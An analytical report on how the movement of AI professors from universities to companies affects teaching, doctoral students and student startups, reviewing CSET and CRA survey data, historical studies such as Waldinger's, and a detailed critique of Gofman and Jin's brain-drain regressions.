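From 2003 to 2020, the share of departing professors who took non-academic jobs moved between about 10% and 18%, with no upward trend. If companies were the cause, that share should have grown. In 2020, 33 people left for such jobs, while 113 moved to other universities and 91 retired. Nor did more professors switch to part-time work, as they would have if dual affiliation had been spreading quickly. In a separate 2020 survey of 105 departments, 32% had lost faculty to industry and 38% had hired from it.

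Departments filled 60% of their tenure-track vacancies in 2011 and 77% in 2020, even though companies began investing heavily in AI in about 2012 and the number of vacancies doubled. Searches for AI specialists seem to have gone better than most. Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, whose work CSET cites, found that AI and related areas made up 18% of advertised computer science posts in 2019 but 26% of the people hired.

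Zwetsloot and Corrigan also doubted that new doctoral graduates had lost interest in academic careers, and concluded that universities had probably created too few posts. Computer science costs more to teach than the humanities or social sciences, so a university that wants to expand it must find new money or take it from other departments, which will resist. Universities may also have been wary of hiring permanent staff during a boom that might end, as earlier ones had in the 1980s and the early 2000s.

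#### How well the argument holds up

The study's weakest point is that it uses all of computer science to represent AI. The number of people leaving for non-academic jobs was 44 in 2014, 24 in 2015 and 42 in 2016. If departures of AI professors had doubled from 10 a year to 20, the increase would have been indistinguishable from that variation.

CSET's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could hide. It estimated that at least 900 professors at American universities could supervise doctoral research in AI. If all 33 of the people who left for non-academic jobs in 2020 had been among those 900, the departure rate would have been 3.7%. If they had been a typical mix of tenure-track professors, it would have been about 0.75%. A department with 20 AI professors would lose one about every 16 months at the higher rate and one about every seven years at the lower rate.

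The success rate of searches also makes the situation look better than it is. CSET acknowledges that when two universities hire from each other, both count as having filled a post, even though the total number of professors and courses hasn't grown. And the survey may not count professors on leave at companies as losses.

Even so, the main conclusion looks right. The survey recorded 339 departures for non-academic jobs from 2011 to 2020. If all 339 people had stayed and universities had still hired everyone they did, there would have been about 28 students per faculty member in 2020 instead of 29. Company hiring was much too small to explain why classes filled up.

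However, this calculation treats all teachers as interchangeable, which is reasonable for an introductory course but not for a seminar on robot learning. CSET showed that departures did not cause the general shortage, but acknowledged that they could matter in particular regions and branches of AI.

### What has changed since 2020

CSET's data end two years before the release of ChatGPT, but CRA's latest survey allows a partial update. In 2025, 7.5% of faculty losses were to industry, a lower share than in any year CSET examined. Departments filled 75% of their tenure-track vacancies across all ranks, well within the earlier range. About 13% of new hires came from industry, much as before the pandemic, though most of them took posts off the tenure track. The 2025 figures include some information and computer engineering departments, so the comparison is not exact, but they give no reason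 to abandon CSET's conclusion.

The survey closed in February 2026, according to the Computing Research Association, so it doesn't cover that summer's departures. It also doesn't show whether the candidates who turned down university posts went to companies or to other universities.

Student demand for computer science has also fallen. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new enrolment in the subject fell 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. Across American four-year colleges, computer science enrolment fell 8.1% in autumn 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*.

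A fall in computer science enrolment does not necessarily mean less demand for AI courses. The Computing Research Association counted new undergraduates in all computing subjects, using a broader sample of departments, and found a rise of 1.2%. Kowatek's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)* reports that computer science enrolment fell across the University of California in 2025 except at San Diego, the only campus that had added a dedicated AI major. Some students seem to be switching to related degrees, where they will still need machine learning teachers.

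Computing departments have also shrunk. The number of tenure-track professors fell at every rank in 2025, by roughly 4.7% overall in the departments that the CRA follows from year to year. Total undergraduate enrolment fell by only 3.1% in the broader sample, so the number of undergraduates per professor probably rose slightly. The number of master's students per professor probably fell, because master's programmes lost about a quarter of their students in one year.

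Industry took so few of the people who left that it can explain only a small part of this contraction. Uncertainty about government money may explain more of it. In *Computing Faculty Hiring Impacted by Federal Funding Agency Uncertainty* (2025), 34% of respondents said this uncertainty had significantly or moderately affected their faculty searches. But Higher Ed Dive reported that tenure-track numbers across all subjects rose by 7% in 2025, so a general squeeze on universities can't be the whole explanation. Departments want to grow again and expect to have about 11.5% more assistant professors within a year.

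#### Berkeley's missing places

Berkeley had 1,029 computer science graduates in 2024–25 and expected 851 the following year and about 350 in 2027, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), which quotes the student newspaper. A reader could easily mistake this drop for a collapse in demand, or possibly for the result of losing professors.

Nelson, then chair of the department, said it was neither. *At Berkeley, the enrollment dip has come from a supply-side constraint* quotes Nelson's explanation that the university had deliberately reduced the number of places. From autumn 2022, Berkeley admitted fewer students to the computer science major and restricted access to most of its advanced undergraduate courses. It did so because teaching costs had risen after a 2020 labour ruling raised teaching assistants' pay.

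Even at a university that companies recruit from heavily, the person in charge blamed a lack of money for the lost places, which fits CSET's explanation. The case also suggests that large courses aren't always easy to cover, because a department may find one lecturer for a class of several hundred but be unable to afford the assistants who mark the work.

Eric Roberts, a Stanford computer scientist whose history of the subject CSET cites, argued that computer science enrolment fell in the mid-1980s because departments without enough teachers raised their entry requirements, not because students lost interest. The fall in enrolment in 2025 may also be partly a result of the teaching shortage, so it does not prove that the shortage is over.

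### What a study of courses would need

No study seems to have compared a department's courses before and after its AI professors left. The CRA survey covers students, staff, salaries and research spending, but it has no section on which courses ran. In 2022, CSET suggested that researchers collect data on AI courses through surveys or from university websites.

Much of the data needed to study this is already public. The *Course Listing* from Harvard's engineering school gives the term and teachers of each course. Stanford's *Computer Science* directory gives the dates of professors' leave, such as Christopher Manning's from October 2025 to June 2026. Researchers would still have to find out which professors spent their leave at a company, but they could often do this from news reports and professors' own web pages. Gofman and Jin's list of AI professors who left between 2004 and 2019 would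 also be a good starting point.

A reasonable study could then go as follows:

1. List every course that each departing professor taught in the three years before leaving.
2. Record whether each course ran in the three years afterwards, who taught it, what post that person held and how many students enrolled.
3. Do the same for similar professors who stayed.
4. Compare the two groups, and separate the results for lecture courses and seminars.

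Suppose that 60% of the courses taught by professors who left were still running two years later, compared with 85% of the courses taught by those who stayed. The estimated effect of leaving would be a drop of 25 percentage points. Without the second group, a researcher would attribute the whole 40% loss to departures, including courses that the department would have dropped anyway. Brown, for example, drops some courses in a normal year.

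The study would also have to count all the department's courses, because a colleague who takes over one course may drop another. Many seminars run under a general "special topics" number, which can stay in use after the subject is dropped, so only old syllabuses would show the change. Some professors also teach less before they leave, so starting the comparison one year before departure could understate the loss.

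Course listings would not show whether the new teacher taught well. To judge that, researchers would need student evaluations or, better, students' grades in later courses, and universities rarely publish either.

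## What happens to doctoral students whose adviser leaves?

Doctoral students whose adviser joins a company can keep working with the adviser remotely, add a second adviser or find a new one. They can also follow the adviser into the company, move to another university, or leave with a master's degree. No survey seems to record how many take each route. Students can usually put off the choice if the adviser is only on leave, but they have to make it if the adviser resigns.

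### The student's options

#### Remote supervision

An adviser on leave can meet students by video, and formally very little changes for them. They keep the same topic, thesis committee and enrolment, so foreign students' visas stay valid. Teaching assistants and students on fellowships keep their pay.

Research assistants are less secure. Under US federal grant rules, a university needs the funding agency's approval if the lead researcher steps away from a project for more than three months, and it may have to name a new lead. The group can keep using the processors it already has, but there may be no one applying for money to replace them.

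The adviser can still write recommendation letters, which may carry more weight with employers in industry if the adviser works at a leading AI company rather than a university. The main danger is delay, because an adviser with a demanding new job may take three weeks to read a draft. The department may not notice for a year that the student is stuck, since the arrangement looks normal from outside.

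#### A co-adviser

A second professor can share supervision with the departed adviser. The departed adviser provides specialist knowledge, while the co-adviser holds weekly meetings, signs forms and may have grant money and computing time to spare. The arrangement doesn't cause visa problems, and the student gains another professor who can write recommendation letters. But co-advisers may put their own students first, and the two advisers can disagree about how much work a dissertation still needs.

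Keeping the departing adviser and adding a co-adviser is probably the best choice for a student with an approved proposal, since the student keeps the same topic and should be delayed by a few months at most. The arrangement can continue after the adviser resigns if the two advisers swap roles. At Stanford, a former professor with an adjunct title cannot be the principal adviser, so the co-adviser would take over that role and the former adviser could stay on as an extra reader.

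#### A new adviser

A new adviser's grants pay for that adviser's own projects, so a student who needs a research assistantship or time on the new group's processors may have to change topic. Changing topic usually means writing a new proposal and finding some new committee members.

An adviser's departure can also delay the degree past the end date on a foreign student's immigration papers. Universities can extend that date, and a change of research topic has long been a valid reason under US rules. But in 2025 the government proposed replacing this flexible system with fixed stays of up to four years, which would make any delay riskier.

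A student whose adviser leaves will still want a recommendation letter from them. A new adviser who has known the student for a year can't say much, and employers may wonder why the former adviser didn't write one.

According to *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026), students of early-career advisers publish more and get more citations, while senior advisers can pass on contacts and prestige. A student who has lost a well-connected adviser but can still use that adviser's contacts might do better with a younger replacement, although younger AI researchers are also the most likely to leave for a company.

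Students can find it hard to ask for a new supervisor. Schmitt and Hansson (2021), in *I didn't want to be a troublemaker*, interviewed 19 doctoral students who had changed supervisors, and noted that the most common trigger is a poor relationship with the supervisor. Asking should be easier when the adviser has taken a job elsewhere, because nobody has to blame anybody. It is more awkward if the adviser is on leave and insists that remote supervision is working.

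#### Following the adviser into the company

Some doctoral students follow their adviser to the company. The best-known example is Hinton's move to Google with two graduate students. Students who move this way get a company salary and much more compute, and they keep an adviser who knows their work.

Students who follow their adviser to a company have a harder time finishing the degree, because the thesis committee has to accept research done there and the company has to let them publish it. A foreign student can usually take an internship that counts towards the degree, but after a year of full-time work as an intern, the student loses the right to a period of work after graduation. A foreign student who drops out to take a permanent job needs a different visa. The adviser, who is now also a manager or senior colleague, may be reluctant to write letters that would help the student leave.

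#### Moving to another university

A student can keep the same topic by applying to join a professor elsewhere who works on it, but most other arrangements change. The new university has to provide funding and computing time, and it may require its own courses and qualifying examination. The student needs a new committee, and a foreign student must transfer the immigration record and start the new programme within about five months. Moving could easily add a year or two to the doctorate, so it makes most sense early on. The departing adviser's letter matters a great deal, because the adviser has to explain why a good student is leaving.

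#### Leaving with a master's degree

Many American doctoral programmes let students who have passed enough courses leave with a master's, usually without needing a thesis committee's approval. Their university funding and computing access then stop. Foreign graduates can normally work in the United States for a year, and for two more if their degree is in a technical subject, unless they already used this permission after an earlier master's.

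For some students, leaving a doctorate early is no hardship. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), the chair of computer science at the University of Chicago describes a star student who quit the doctorate for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. Nothing in the story suggests that the student's adviser had left, so a student who leaves early after losing an adviser might have left anyway.

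### How the student's year changes the cost

The table gives rough estimates based on Stanford's six-year timetable. They are not measurements.

| Stage | Already in place | Probably the cheapest option | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Nothing fixed | New adviser | None |
| Years 2–3 | An adviser, some courses, perhaps a first paper | New adviser in a nearby subject | Up to six months |
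| Year 4 | Qualifying examination, a committee, perhaps a proposal | Co-adviser | A few months, or about a year with a new topic |
| Years 5–6 | Approved proposal, half-finished papers | Co-adviser | A few months, or up to two years with a new topic |
| Last few months | A nearly complete dissertation | Remote supervision | Almost none |

For most of the doctorate, losing an adviser does more harm the later it happens. The harm falls sharply near the end, because a student who is only polishing chapters needs little more than comments, signatures and recommendation letters.

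A leave can also delay students who wait for the adviser to come back. Suppose an adviser takes a two-year leave just as a student begins the second year. The student waits, passes the qualifying examination in the adviser's speciality, and is starting the fourth year when the adviser resigns. Changing advisers now delays the student by a year or more, rather than the few months it would have taken in the second year. If Gonzalez is right that most colleagues on leave will stay in industry, second-year students would be wise to find a co-adviser immediately, even if the adviser intends to return.

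### Confidentiality

Advisers save students a lot of time by telling them which ideas are not worth trying. An adviser at a company may know that an idea fails from unpublished experiments, but have signed a contract not to discuss them. For example, a student might plan to spend six months on a new way of stabilising the training of large models that the adviser's team has already tried without success. The adviser cannot say so, and even "I'd work on something else" would be a hint. A cautious adviser may stop commenting on anything close to the company's work, which is quite likely the subject the student came to study.

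A company might also use an unpublished idea that a student shares with an adviser it employs, and the adviser's contract may give the company rights to inventions the adviser contributes to. If the company later publishes something similar, the student cannot know whether it developed the idea independently.

Papers that students write with an adviser who has joined a company may need the company's approval, and students write many of their papers with their advisers. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorted computer scientists into three groups by how independent they were of their advisers. The group averages ranged from 3.45 to 4.08 papers per person during the doctorate, with 49% to 69% of them written with the adviser. That is two or three joint papers per student, about as many papers as some dissertations contain.

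In the same study, the most independent students published as much during the doctorate as the least independent ones, so frequent co-authorship with an adviser isn't necessary for a good publication record. But the independent students had presumably chosen to work that way or had a talent for it, which may not be true of a student who loses an adviser unexpectedly.

A student and adviser can reduce the risk by agreeing in writing which subjects are off limits, and by using only public models and university computers. A co-adviser can handle whatever the adviser can't discuss. But the adviser's new knowledge will be less useful the further the dissertation is from the adviser's current job. Confidentiality probably matters least in theoretical subjects, where companies keep less secret, and most in the training of large models.

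### Mathematics students in Nazi Germany

Comparing students whose advisers joined companies with students whose advisers stayed would be misleading. Companies hire the most successful professors, who tend to attract the strongest students, so those students might do well even if the departure hurt them. A convincing study would have to examine professors who left for reasons unrelated to their students' prospects.

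*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the Nazi government's expulsion of professors as a historical example. In April 1933 the government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 the law had removed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3%. Göttingen lost ten of its 17, while many departments lost none.

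Waldinger's data cover 690 students who completed doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. The study worked as follows:

1. Score each professor by the citations to papers published in top journals from 1925 to 1932, divided by eight years. Two papers with ten and six citations give a score of 2.
2. Average the scores in each of the 33 departments to measure the quality of its faculty.
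3. Calculate how much the dismissals changed each department's average and its number of students per professor.
4. Compare how students' results changed in the affected departments with how they changed elsewhere.

The comparison uses changes, so Göttingen's having been a better department to begin with does not affect the result. Waldinger also compared students who graduated in the same year, which removes the effect of policies that applied to every university. Leaving out Jewish students did not change the results.

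The effects were large. The table shows the change associated with an increase in faculty quality of one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in mathematics | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
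| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

A fall of the same size in faculty quality would therefore cut an average student's chance of becoming a full professor by roughly half.

But these figures measure the average quality of a whole department, which doesn't always fall when students lose an adviser. Suppose three professors have scores of 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2. The average falls to 1.5 if the strongest leaves but rises to 2.5 if the weakest leaves, and in both cases the departing professor's students lose their adviser. Average quality rose in ten of the German departments that dismissed people.

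Times Higher Education reported Waldinger's finding that the dismissals did the most harm to students whose supervisors were highly cited. Waldinger also ruled out a higher number of students per professor as the only cause.

The data also mix two kinds of student. A thesis typically took about three years, so someone who graduated in 1934 could have lost a supervisor halfway through, while someone who graduated in 1938 had probably started after the dismissals and never had the better supervisor. The records include only people who finished, so they omit anyone who gave up.

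#### How far this applies to AI

Waldinger argued that the results are relevant to modern American universities because mathematicians in the 1930s already worked much as academics do now, with journals, conferences and very similar recommendation letters. That is a fair comparison of how research is organised, but the advisers' situations are very different. Most of the dismissed professors soon fled abroad, and those who stayed could no longer use university resources, so they could hardly supervise anyone. A professor at Meta can still answer a student's emails quickly and may be able to help the student find a job. The study therefore probably overstates how much supervision and how many contacts an AI student would lose.

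Evidence from mathematics students in the 1930s may understate the money and equipment that AI students lose when an adviser leaves. A mathematician in 1934 could finish a thesis without a computing cluster or a research grant. Becoming a full professor is also a poor measure of success for AI students who would rather work in industry.

German states did not want to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time, so many posts stayed empty for years. A department today has a similar problem when it must hold a post open for a professor on leave.

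Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, suggests that doctoral students are hurt more by a professor's departure than the colleagues who remain. The quality of a department had no effect on how much its professors produced, but it had a large effect on doctoral students, probably because they do not yet have a professional network outside their university. An adviser who keeps introducing students to people after leaving could therefore prevent part of the harm.

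### Advisers and collaborators who die

Researchers also use unexpected deaths to study the loss of a colleague, because these too have little to do with the prospects of the people left behind. In a 2010 paper, the economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors found that a scientist's close collaborators became 5% to 8% less productive after the scientist died, according to Inside Higher Ed. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2015), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell studied the early deaths of 4,714 American inventors. Eight years after a death, the inventor's co-inventors earned 4% less and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they would have if the inventor had lived.

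Most of these collaborators were presumably established professionals, not students. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, used publications and citations to measure how similar collaborators' research was. They found that the death of an eminent life scientist significantly reduced high-quality output only among collaborators whose research was similar to the scientist's. This suggests that losing an adviser could affect students more, since their research is usually among the closest to the adviser's.

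An adviser's death ends all contact, so these studies probably overstate how much advice an AI student loses when an adviser moves to a company. Students can recover even from a death. In Plantae's *View From the Trenches*, a former doctoral student describes how the members of one group joined another laboratory and changed their projects after their adviser died. Two and a half years later, all of them had finished or were about to. The former student gives much of the credit to the other students and a supportive programme. The account comes from outside AI, but AI students could also join another group together if a colleague of their adviser has enough money to take them all.

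Such stories tend to come from people who finished. In *Doctoral "orphans"*, Wisker and Robinson studied British and international students who had lost a supervisor, and described damage to their confidence and academic identity. They concentrated on students who completed the degree, so their work can show how people cope but not how many fail. A supervisor who moves to a company can at least brief a successor. For *Picking up the pieces*, Wisker and Robinson interviewed experienced supervisors about taking over students and handing them on, and they treat the handover as a task for both the outgoing and incoming supervisors.

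### Advisers who start companies

The study closest to the situation in AI, Roche's *Academic Entrepreneurship*, is about advisers who found companies. It followed 2,536 doctoral students in computing, engineering and the life sciences, along with 434 professors, at an elite American university between 2001 and 2017. It compared students whose adviser was involved in a startup during their doctorate with other students of the same adviser, so the results do not simply reflect differences between founders and other professors.

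Students with a founder as adviser published less, and the gap grew with the number of years they spent under one:

| Years with a founder as adviser | Approximate change in publications | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −14% | No |
| 3–4 | −26% | Yes |
| 5 or more | −39% | Yes |

The last figure may exaggerate the effect. The average doctorate in the data took about five years, so a student who spent longer than that with a founder may have been progressing slowly for other reasons.

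*Academic Entrepreneurship* also reports that these students were less likely to become professors and more likely to join consulting firms. Roche found little sign that founders had attracted weaker students, and thought the most likely explanation was that students got less training. There is weak evidence that students with the best earlier grades lost about half as much.

Roche's study has an advantage over the others because the advisers were alive, well connected and often still nearby. Their students still published less, which suggests that being able to reach an adviser doesn't make up for losing the adviser's attention. Professors on leave at a company are probably even less available. But a leave that actually ends after two years might do little damage, if the results for one or two years are a guide.

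The study is still weaker causal evidence than the German one. Professors choose when to found a company, and they may do so just when their own and their students' research is changing direction. Only about a tenth of the students were in computer science departments, and the data end before the current boom.

### AI students and advisers on record

Koyejo's group at Stanford would be a good place to observe these effects. In August 2026, a month after Koyejo joined Meta, the website of Stanford Trustworthy AI Research still listed Koyejo as head of the group, with 16 doctoral students and six postdocs. Koyejo's personal page, *Sanmi Koyejo*, still listed the Stanford post in July. Academic websites are often out of date, so these pages don't establish whether Koyejo is still supervising.

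If the move is a leave, all 16 students could probably keep Koyejo as their official adviser, but if it becomes a resignation, everyone who has not finished will need a new principal adviser. Most professors could not take on 16 more students, so the group would probably have to split up. The postdocs could help from day to day, but they are on short contracts and may be looking for jobs themselves.

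Compute and confidentiality could both become problems for the student behind Marin 32B. The name indicates that the model has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. A common training method needs around 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, or 512 gigabytes in total. Seven processors with 80 gigabytes each could just about hold that, but finishing the training in a reasonable time takes many more. A student can't do this sort of research without a sponsor. According to 张, Koyejo joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so continuing to advise on Marin would mean helping to build an open model while working for a company with competing models.

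Rahul Jain's students may find it easier to get the compute they need. 张 reports that before joining Google DeepMind, Jain worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for small open models. Experiments on small models need far less equipment, so a student could more easily continue them in another group.

Some students have done well by following an adviser. Akcigit and colleagues treat Hinton's move to Google as the start of a wider shift of AI research towards large companies. Two of his students went with him, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. But both students had helped to build AlexNet, and Google wanted them as well as Hinton. An average second-year student is unlikely to get the same offer.

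Advisers have said much more in public about these moves than students have. Gonzalez, who expressed doubts about returning to graduate students with little equipment, is a professor, and no student of Koyejo or Jain seems to have given a public account. Students who still need a recommendation letter from their adviser have a good reason not to complain to a journalist, so their silence is not evidence that they are satisfied.

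## Do students found fewer companies after their professors leave?

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that North American universities that lost AI professors went on to produce fewer founders of AI companies, and that these companies raised less money. They used public records of startups, which usually give the founder's degree, the date and sometimes the money raised. Such records make startups one of the few student outcomes that researchers can study without asking anyone for information. The study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in February 2024, is still the main direct evidence on how departures affect students.

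Two sets of numbers are in circulation. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, summarised results that the researchers presented at Stanford in October 2019. Gofman (2021), in *The AI brain drain*, was still using the same founders and startups two years later. The manuscript of July 2022 has a larger sample and a much smaller effect:

| | Versions of 2019–2021 | Manuscript of 2022 |
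|---|---|---|
| AI founders | 363 | 504 |
| AI startups | 177 | 432 |
| Universities | 69 | 84 |
| Fall in founders for one standard deviation more tenured departures | 13% | Nearly 5% |

The 2022 figures are more reliable because the researchers had data on more founders and had revised the analysis for the journal's referees. But the estimate shrank by more than half between versions, so it probably depends a good deal on which universities and startups are in the sample.

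### Counting founders and professors

Gofman and Jin took their data on founders from Crunchbase, a database of startups that labels each company with keywords. They treated a company as an AI startup if its keywords included terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" or "robotics". They counted people who finished their highest degree between 2010 and 2018 and started such a company afterwards, which excludes students who founded one while still enrolled. For comparison, they collected 1,531 founders of other information technology companies.

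About 26% of the AI founders held a doctorate, against 9% of the comparison group, and slightly fewer had a business degree. They started their companies an average of 2.4 years after graduating, and only 13% did so in the city where they had studied.

There were only 504 founders, an average of six per university over nine graduating classes, or two every three years. Most universities had none in a typical year, while Stanford produced 125 and MIT 113 between 2004 and 2018.

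The researchers searched LinkedIn for AI-related job titles and for the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members at the three largest AI conferences. They then removed everyone who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, which left 4,086 profiles. They counted a professor as leaving in the year a company job first appeared on the profile, even if the university post continued. This gave 211 full and partial departures from 2004 to 2018, 143 of them by tenured professors.

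In a check of four universities, the profiles covered 71% of the AI professors listed on their websites. Most of the others had no LinkedIn page. Professors who move to companies are probably more likely to have one, so the researchers may have missed a smaller share of the professors who left than of AI professors overall.

### The brain-drain measure

For each university and year, Gofman and Jin divided the number of AI professors who left by the number the university had. They then averaged these shares over several years before a class of students graduated. For a class graduating from university *j* in year *t*, the measure for departures four to six years earlier is

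D = ⅓ × (L₆/N₆ + L₅/N₅ + L₄/N₄)

where L₆ is the number of AI professors who left six years before graduation and N₆ is the number on the faculty that year. The researchers calculated the same average for departures one to three years before graduation, and did both separately for tenured and untenured professors.

In the hypothetical department of 20 AI professors, three tenured professors leave in 2012 and nobody leaves in 2013 or 2014. The yearly shares are 15%, 0% and 0%, so the measure for the class of 2018 is their average, 5%. Averaging over three years makes the measure less sensitive to errors in departure dates, which are likely when a professor takes leave before resigning.

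### The regression

The researchers then estimated this equation:

ln(1 + Fⱼₜ) = αₜ + θⱼ + βDⱼₜ + φRⱼₜ + εⱼₜ

F is the number of people who graduated from university *j* in year *t* and later founded an AI company. The term αₜ controls for whatever affected all universities in the same year, including the fact that 2018 graduates had had less time to start a company. The term θⱼ controls for permanent differences between universities, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley. R is the computer science department's research ranking, and ε is everything else.

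β shows whether a university that lost more of its AI professors than usual then produced fewer founders than its own past and the national trend would predict. Taking logarithms makes the result roughly a percentage. The researchers added one to F because zero has no logarithm, and this affects the size of the effect.

### Which departures mattered

| Who left | Years before graduation | Estimate of β | Standard error | Statistically clear? |
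|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professors | 4–6 | −3.90 | 1.07 | Yes |
| Tenured professors | 1–3 | −0.82 | 0.58 | No |
| Untenured professors | 4–6 | +0.16 | 1.85 | No |
| Untenured professors | 1–3 | −2.81 | 2.19 | No |

As a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically clear if it is at least twice its standard error, and only the first estimate meets that threshold. One standard deviation of that measure is 1.2 percentage points, and 3.90 × 0.012 is about 0.047, the headline fall of nearly 5%.

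Gofman and Jin suggest that untenured professors' departures matter less because these professors supervise fewer doctoral students and sometimes leave after failing to get tenure. That is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it because the last estimate is large and very imprecise. The true value could easily be anywhere from −7 to +1.5.

The result for recent tenured departures is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers limited the sample to universities with at least two, three or four AI professors in 2004, the estimate for departures one to three years before graduation was between −2.0 and −2.9 and statistically significant. So in departments with an established AI group, students seem to have founded fewer companies even when the professor left during their studies.

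The fall in founders came almost entirely from universities whose computer science departments ranked in the top ten. At these universities, a one-standard-deviation rise in tenured departures over the six years was associated with about 15% fewer founders. The estimate for all other universities was close to zero.

Among AI professors, only the departures of those who worked on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, had a clear effect. That effect was about equally strong for founders with master's degrees and founders with doctorates. For founders with only a bachelor's degree, it was less than half as strong and not statistically clear. In earlier versions of the paper, founders with doctorates were the most affected.

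Gofman also reported two results that are missing from the 2022 manuscript. When a university replaced a professor with someone of similar standing, the departure had no measurable effect on startups, but when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university, the effect was worse. Partial departures did more harm than full ones, possibly because a professor who keeps the post prevents the department from hiring a successor. Both results make sense, but Gofman gave no figures for either, and splitting 211 departures by type of replacement must leave some very small groups.

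### How large is a 5% effect?

One standard deviation of brain drain means losing 1.2% of AI professors a year for three years, which is a quarter of one person at the average university in the sample, which had seven. If such a university loses one tenured professor in those three years, the equation implies a fall of about 17%. Gofman and Jin also ran a simpler version that used only whether a university had lost any tenured AI professor in that period, and found a similar fall of about 20%.

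The headline effect amounts to less than one founder per university over nine years. Five per cent of six founders is 0.3 of a founder. With the earlier sample, which had about five founders per university, it would be a quarter. Strictly, the percentage applies to the number of founders plus one. At a university with the average 0.67 founders a year, that makes the loss about 0.08 a year, or 0.7 over the nine classes.

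The average value of the measure across all 84 universities implies that about 15 more people would have founded companies if professors had stayed, in addition to the 504 who did. The real number would be higher if professors mostly left universities that produced many founders, as happened at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Even 50 more founders would be only five or six a year across the United States and Canada. Losing a star professor may noticeably reduce the number of startups from one department, but such departures can't have made much difference to the supply of AI companies over this period.

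### The money that startups raised

The researchers also asked whether the startups that students did found raised less money in their early rounds, through Series A, which is usually the first large investment by venture capital firms. They compared startups founded in the same city and year, and accounted for the founders' degrees and the size of the founding team.

An increase of one standard deviation in tenured departures four to six years before graduation was associated with 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million. According to Mishra and colleagues, the 2019 version reported falls of 22% in first-round funding and 28% in Series A funding, so this estimate has been much more stable than the one for founders. Untenured departures again had no clear effect.

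When tenured professors left one to three years before students graduated, the effect on funding was about 17%. The manuscript's introduction states the opposite, but this figure appears in both the main table of funding results and the text beside it. Whether the professor left early or late therefore seems to have made little difference to funding.

These results are based on 238 founder-startup pairs, because funding amounts were often missing. That is a small sample for a regression that also estimates a separate effect for every university, city and founding year.

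### Did the departures cause the fall?

In 2019 the researchers described a "negative causal effect". By 2022 they called it a "negative relationship" and listed reasons to interpret it as causal. The more careful wording is right because professors choose when to leave. A declining department may lose professors and good students at about the same time, and the loss of professors would then look like the cause of the loss of students.

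Economists often deal with this problem by finding an *instrument*, something that pushes professors out but has no other connection with their students' startups. The dismissals of 1933 were close to an instrument in Waldinger's study of mathematics students in Nazi Germany, but Gofman and Jin had no equivalent. Their equation removes permanent differences between universities and changes that affected all of them, but changes in one city or at one university remained a problem.

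#### Changes in the city

A local slump that drove out professors and discouraged startups can't be the whole explanation for why fewer students founded companies. It should have affected founders who stayed in the city most, but 87% of founders set up elsewhere, and their numbers clearly fell. When the researchers combined all professors over all six years, the effect appeared only among founders who had moved away.

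The researchers also conclude that founders who moved were more affected than those who stayed. This is doubtful for early departures of tenured professors, which produce the main result. The estimates are −2.8 for founders who moved and −2.1 for those who stayed. Because the numbers are so small, these estimates are close to absolute changes in the number of founders. Only about one founder in eight stayed, so a similar absolute fall is a much larger percentage of that group, and founders who stayed may well have been more affected.

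#### Changes at the university

The researchers also tested whether a general problem at the university, such as a new rule on intellectual property or a cut in support for student entrepreneurs, could explain the fall in AI founders. Such a problem would affect students starting any kind of technology company, so they repeated the analysis for founders of IT companies outside AI. None of the estimates was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that a general problem was an unlikely explanation.

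This test is much weaker than it sounds for the number of founders. The estimate for early tenured departures was −3.00 for other IT founders, about three-quarters of the −3.90 for AI founders, but its standard error was more than twice as large. The estimate for other IT founders was not statistically significant because it was imprecise, and it is compatible with an equal fall in both groups.

The same test is far more convincing for funding. The estimates were −18.9 for AI startups and +0.2 for the others, so whatever reduced the money AI founders raised did not visibly affect their classmates in other parts of the industry.

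#### A test the researchers did not report

A professor's departure in 2016 cannot have affected students who graduated in 2014. If the 2014 class already had unusually few founders, the department probably had problems before the professor left, and the departure may not have caused the fall. The researchers could have checked this by adding departures after graduation to the equation, but the manuscript does not include this check.

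The main result held in every other version they tried. They replaced the logarithm with a similar function, used yes-or-no measures of departure, and restricted the sample in ten different ways. The estimate for early tenured departures stayed between −3.6 and −5.4 in all ten restricted samples. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one specification, and I think a causal effect is probable for funding and possible for the number of founders.

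### Why students who barely met the professor?

A professor's departure matters more when it comes four to six years before a student graduates than when it comes halfway through the degree. Gofman and Jin's explanation is that a professor who leaves that early has often gone before the student arrives, so the student learns nothing from them, whereas even a year or two of overlap passes on some knowledge.

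The researchers conclude that AI founders need specialist knowledge of their own, perhaps to see what a new technique could do or to recognise a good engineer in an interview. The economist Edward Lazear had proposed that entrepreneurs do best with a balance of skills and can hire specialists for the rest. If that were true of AI, losing a professor should hardly affect whether students found companies, especially with so many free courses and so much open-source software available.

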